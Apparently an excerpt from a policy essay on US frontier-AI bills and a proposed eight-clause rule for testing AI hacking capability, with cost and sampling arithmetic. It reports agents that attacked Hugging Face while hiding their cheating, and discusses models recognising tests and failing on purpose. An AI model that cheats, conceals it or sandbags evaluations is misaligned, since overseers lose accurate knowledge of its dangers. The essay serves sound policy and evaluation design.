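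Anthropic may have used its influence on a rival bill as well. Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to* relayed a report by the news outlet Punchbowl, based on unnamed sources, that disagreements with Anthropic had held up a Senate bill. Anthropic reportedly objected to giving the Commerce Department an ongoing power to seek injunctions, but also wanted to require companies to disclose their systems' risks to the public. Its lower compute threshold and whistleblower protections, which the FRONTIER Act lacks, also suggest that it was not simply seeking the weakest possible law.

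### Where the bills stood in December 2026

The FRONTIER Act was still a proposal at the beginning of December. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that the House referred it to two committees on the day its sponsors introduced it. According to Saxena, Obernolte told a conference in September that he hoped for a hearing in November and a vote on a combined AI package in December.

In the November elections, the Democrats won majorities in both chambers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 1 December 2026) cited a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte. Her version would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one. It would also expand incident reporting and add audits of AI systems that help build new models.

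The change on state laws answers a major criticism. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the June draft on which the FRONTIER Act is based the best federal framework for advanced AI yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good because it displaced so many state laws. Whatever Trahan decides, if the House does not finish with this bill before the current Congress ends in January 2027, it would need a new one.

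### A ban on "superintelligence"

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would forbid any person or entity to develop or deploy "superintelligent" AI. The ban would depend only on the AI's capability, regardless of how much money or computing power the developer used. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty", which usually means dissolving the company.

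The bill's summary gives two definitions of superintelligence. One is an AI system that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. This describes general ability, which is not itself a hazard. Some current models already outdo most people at mathematics, translation and programming, so a prosecutor could argue that they qualify. A developer could reply that the comparison should be with the best human experts. The other is a system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, which is a hazard but one that nobody can test for directly.

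Sanders and Casar had not released the full text when they announced the plan on 3 September, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). A later review by the law firm Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), reported that they had introduced the bill that month. The review listed different criteria, including the ability to speed up AI research, enter secured computer systems without permission and keep running when a person tries to shut the system down. If the ability to break into secured systems were enough on its own, the ban would cover models that companies now use to find flaws in their own software.

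The ban would apply to small laboratories as well as OpenAI, so it would avoid the gaps that size thresholds leave. But a developer may not know that a model is superintelligent until after training it, when a ban on development would come too late. Sanders and Casar would therefore also pause "advanced AI development" until a new federal agency had written rules for it. The summary does not define advanced AI. Officials would have to decide which projects to pause before anyone knew what the models could do, so they would probably need a proxy such as training compute.

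### A draft rule for cyber capability

A narrower rule could specify one hazard and how to measure it. The following draft has eight clauses. Its numbers are invented, and a regulator would replace them with better ones.

> Clause 1: Capability. This law applies to any AI model that can break into a well-defended computer network by itself, or that enables a person without expert skills to do so when that person could not without AI.

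The clause leaves out models that only explain how attacks work or help programmers fix ordinary bugs. It also uses a baseline that stays the same as AI improves. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, counts help with a weapon only if that help is "not publicly available". Once a foreign company publishes a dangerous open-weight model, a US developer could argue that its own model's help is publicly available. Another part of the bill closes this gap for information by ignoring what people can get only from other AI models, but it does not clearly close it for other kinds of assistance.

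> Clause 2. Test. Testers switch off the model's safeguards and isolate the test from the internet. They give the model ordinary hacking tools and a fixed amount of time and computing power, and ask it to break into practice networks it has not seen before.

New networks are needed because a model may have learned the solutions to old ones during training. The isolation is meant to prevent another break-in like the one at Hugging Face. Proposals for AI laws often leave out such details. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes an OpenAI plan for covering how to override state laws in far more detail than how to measure, where to set thresholds or who would carry out the assessments. The article that proposed a separate tier for dual-use hazards also left lawmakers to decide who would run the tests.

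Even a detailed test can overstate or understate what a model can do. A practice network may have no staff to notice an intruder and respond, so a model that succeeds there could still fail against a real bank. A model can also fail a test because the testers gave it poor tools or too little time, and a more patient criminal might still succeed with it.

Models that can recognise a test create a harder problem, because they might do badly on purpose. Axios reported that the agents that attacked Hugging Face acknowledged to one another that they were breaking instructions, and tried to hide their cheating. Their behaviour shows that models can act on what they know about being supervised, although these agents were trying to complete a test, not conceal their ability.

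Suppose a model can complete 30 percent of attacks but recognises half of the tests and deliberately fails those. It will score about 15 percent, so the testers would underestimate the danger by half, however many times they repeated the test.

Testers can make this less likely by building networks that look like those of real companies. They can also train a copy of the model further on hacking tasks, which may draw out abilities that it does not show when asked. After release, the developer's records of real use can reveal attacks more skilful than the test results suggested. The law could also treat clear evidence of deliberate failure as a reason to impose safeguards. None of these measures is certain to work, so a regulator should lower its estimate of the danger after a low score but continue monitoring.

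> Clause 3: Threshold. A model exceeds the threshold if it completes at least 20 percent of attacks. Testers make 100 attempts, and another 400 if the result is between 12 and 28 percent.

The extra attempts deal with chance. If a model's true success rate is 20 percent, the standard error over 100 attempts is

√(0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 100) = 0.04,

or four percentage points, so the score will usually fall between 12 and 28 percent. With 400 attempts the standard error is two points, and the usual range narrows to between 16 and 24 percent. More attempts cannot show whether 20 percent is the right place for the threshold. For that, officials would need to compare models' scores with how much damage people do with them in practice.

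### Deciding who must take the test

> Clause 4: Coverage. A developer must submit a model for full testing if its training will use more than 10^25 operations. Before releasing any other model, a developer must run a short automated screening test and submit the model for full testing if it scores above a set level.

This clause uses compute as a first filter, as Heim and Koessler recommended. The screening test might catch a dangerous model that a small developer trained efficiently. It could consist of a few hundred written questions and programming tasks, marked automatically.

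Ball and Ramakrishnan object that nobody can be sure during training what the finished model will be able to do. A developer might discover a dangerous capability only after many employees have had access to the weights, or after a thief has copied them. To reduce this risk, the law could require testing at 10^25 operations and again each time the total doubles. A training run of 10^26 operations would stop for tests at 1, 2, 4 and 8 times 10^25, and the developer would also test the finished model. If each test costs $1 million, the four extra tests would cost $4 million. The developer would also have to protect the weights from theft as soon as training passed 10^25 operations, even if no test had found a dangerous capability.

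A model could still become dangerous between two tests, or after release when someone gives it better tools. The developer should therefore have to repeat the test before adding tools that could help with an attack.

### The incentive not to test

> Clause 5: Testers. A government body runs the full test or assigns it to a licensed laboratory. The developer pays a fixed fee and cannot choose the laboratory. Employees and contractors may report an untested or wrongly tested model to the government, and no employer may punish them for it.

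Ball and Ramakrishnan's other objection is that a rule triggered by a known danger rewards developers for not looking for it. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that its model is dangerous. The test costs $1 million, and a bad result would require $20 million of safeguards. If testing is voluntary, skipping it saves

$1 million + 0.1 × $20 million = $3 million

on average. The developer might still test, because it fears lawsuits or cares about the victims, but the law would be working against it.

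Compulsory testing removes the choice if officials enforce it. If they catch one in four developers that skip the test, the fine must exceed $12 million to make skipping unprofitable. They can cheaply catch more developers whose models are already on sale, since anyone with an ordinary account can run the short screening test. Models that a company uses only internally are harder to find.

A developer could also submit a weakened copy of its model, or train the model to fail. The clause protects employees because they are the people most likely to know about this. The June draft that the FRONTIER Act came from protected whistleblowers, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes, but the Act itself does not. Anthropic's draft does.

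The assigned laboratory is meant to address another incentive. Under the FRONTIER Act, a very large developer hires its own assessor from among the licensed organisations. The bill has strict conflict-of-interest rules and lets the Under Secretary revoke an assessor's licence, but an assessor that wants its contract renewed still has a reason to be lenient. A government body has no such reason, though it may lack skilled staff or come under political pressure. The UK AI Security Institute's tests of GPT-6 Astra show that a government can at least run tests of this kind before a model's release.

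### Who must act, and what they must do

> Clause 6: Duties. Anyone who holds a model above the threshold must protect its weights from theft and contain any test of its hacking ability. Anyone who offers the model to others must also block requests for help with attacks, unless they have checked the user's need for it. They must be able to shut the model down, and must report any theft or loss of control within 72 hours.

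The duties apply to anyone who holds the model, including a three-person start-up, OpenAI and a cloud company that runs a model somebody else developed. An ordinary customer has no duties, because sending requests to a model on someone else's servers doesn't count as holding it.

A small firm may be unable to afford the safeguards, and would then have to keep the model private or let a larger company run it. This is a heavy burden, but exempting the firm would expose the public to the same danger. The government could subsidise the firm's test and lend it a standard set of filters.

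If a holder ignored its duties, officials could suspend the model for all users, using a procedure like the FRONTIER Act's. They would have to publish their reasons, grant a hearing and let the order lapse unless they justified it again. The test result would give them evidence that the June letter to Anthropic lacked, and they could act before an attack, which the AI Kill Switch Act would not allow.

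> Clause 7: Open weights. Nobody may publish the weights of a model above the threshold. The agency may make an exception if the model adds nothing to what anyone can already download. If a developer plans to publish a model's weights, testers must try to remove its safeguards through further training before they test it.

The FRONTIER Act treats the release of a model's weights as a significant change that requires a new public report but not permission. The Secretary of Commerce could later suspend the model, but the order would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act with them. It would not bind an unrelated person who had already downloaded a copy, so the draft rule applies before the weights are released.

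This is the most burdensome clause in the draft. Many independent researchers and small security firms rely on open-weight models because they cannot get vetted access to closed ones, and the clause would take a useful tool from some of them. It would also be as hard to enforce in China as the state laws. A criminal could download a Chinese model and run it privately, so the ban would mainly delay attackers.

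The exception at the end of the clause limits how much the clause harms competition. Once an equally dangerous model is freely available, keeping a US developer from publishing its own protects almost nobody. But the exception has to be strict, or a series of small increases in danger could add up to a large one.

> Clause 8: Revision. The agency reviews the test and all thresholds every year, and may raise or lower the thresholds. It also tests a random sample of the models that do not need the full test under Clause 4.

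If companies repair their networks quickly, a model with a score of 20 percent becomes less dangerous and the threshold can rise. If small models become more capable, the compute figure in Clause 4 can fall, a change the FRONTIER Act would not allow. The random sample is meant to show how many dangerous models the compute threshold and screening test miss.

Revising the draft can improve how it measures hacking ability, but the draft would still not cover dangers nobody had identified. Each additional capability would need its own definition and test, so Congress might also want the largest developers to report any worrying ability they discover.

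### Forty models and an imperfect test

An invented example shows what the choice of coverage can cost. Suppose developers are about to release 40 models, 4 of which are dangerous. The full test detects a dangerous model 90 percent of the time and wrongly flags a harmless one 10 percent of the time. Large developers made 12 of the models, including 3 of the dangerous ones. The average results would be:

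| | Test all 40 models | Test only the 12 from large developers |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models found | 3.6 | 2.7 |
| Harmless models wrongly flagged | 3.6 | 0.9 |
| Dangerous models missed | 0.4 | 1.3 |

When officials test only the large developers' models, three quarters of the models they flag are dangerous. Testing all 40 models misses fewer dangerous ones, but half of the models it flags are harmless, because 36 of the 40 are harmless. The test wrongly flags 10 percent of those 36 and correctly flags 90 percent of the 4 dangerous models, which on average is 3.6 models in each case.

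The better choice depends on how much harm the extra tests would prevent. At $1 million each, the 28 extra tests cost $28 million. They flag 3.6 more models, of which 0.9 are dangerous and 2.7 harmless, and safeguards for these cost another $72 million. The total is $100 million, or

$100 million ÷ 0.9 ≈ $111 million

for each additional dangerous model found. If an unprotected model would probably help criminals do $500 million of damage, testing everyone is worth the money. If it would do $20 million of damage, testing only the large developers is better. Cheaper safeguards would strengthen the case for testing everyone, and a shortage of qualified testers would weaken it.

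The screening test in Clause 4 is a compromise. Suppose it costs $50,000 per model and selects 8 of the 28 models from smaller developers, with a 90 percent chance that the dangerous one is among them. Screening costs $1.4 million and the 8 full tests cost $8 million. On average, the full tests flag 0.81 dangerous models and 0.71 harmless ones, whose safeguards cost about $30 million. The total is just under $40 million, or about $49 million for each additional dangerous model found, less than half the cost of testing every model.

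These figures assume that officials know who made the dangerous models, which they would not. If small developers had made none of the four, the money spent testing their models would be wasted, but if they had made three, testing only the large companies would miss most of the dangerous models. A regulator that began with the large developers could use the random sample in Clause 8 to estimate how many dangerous models small developers had made.
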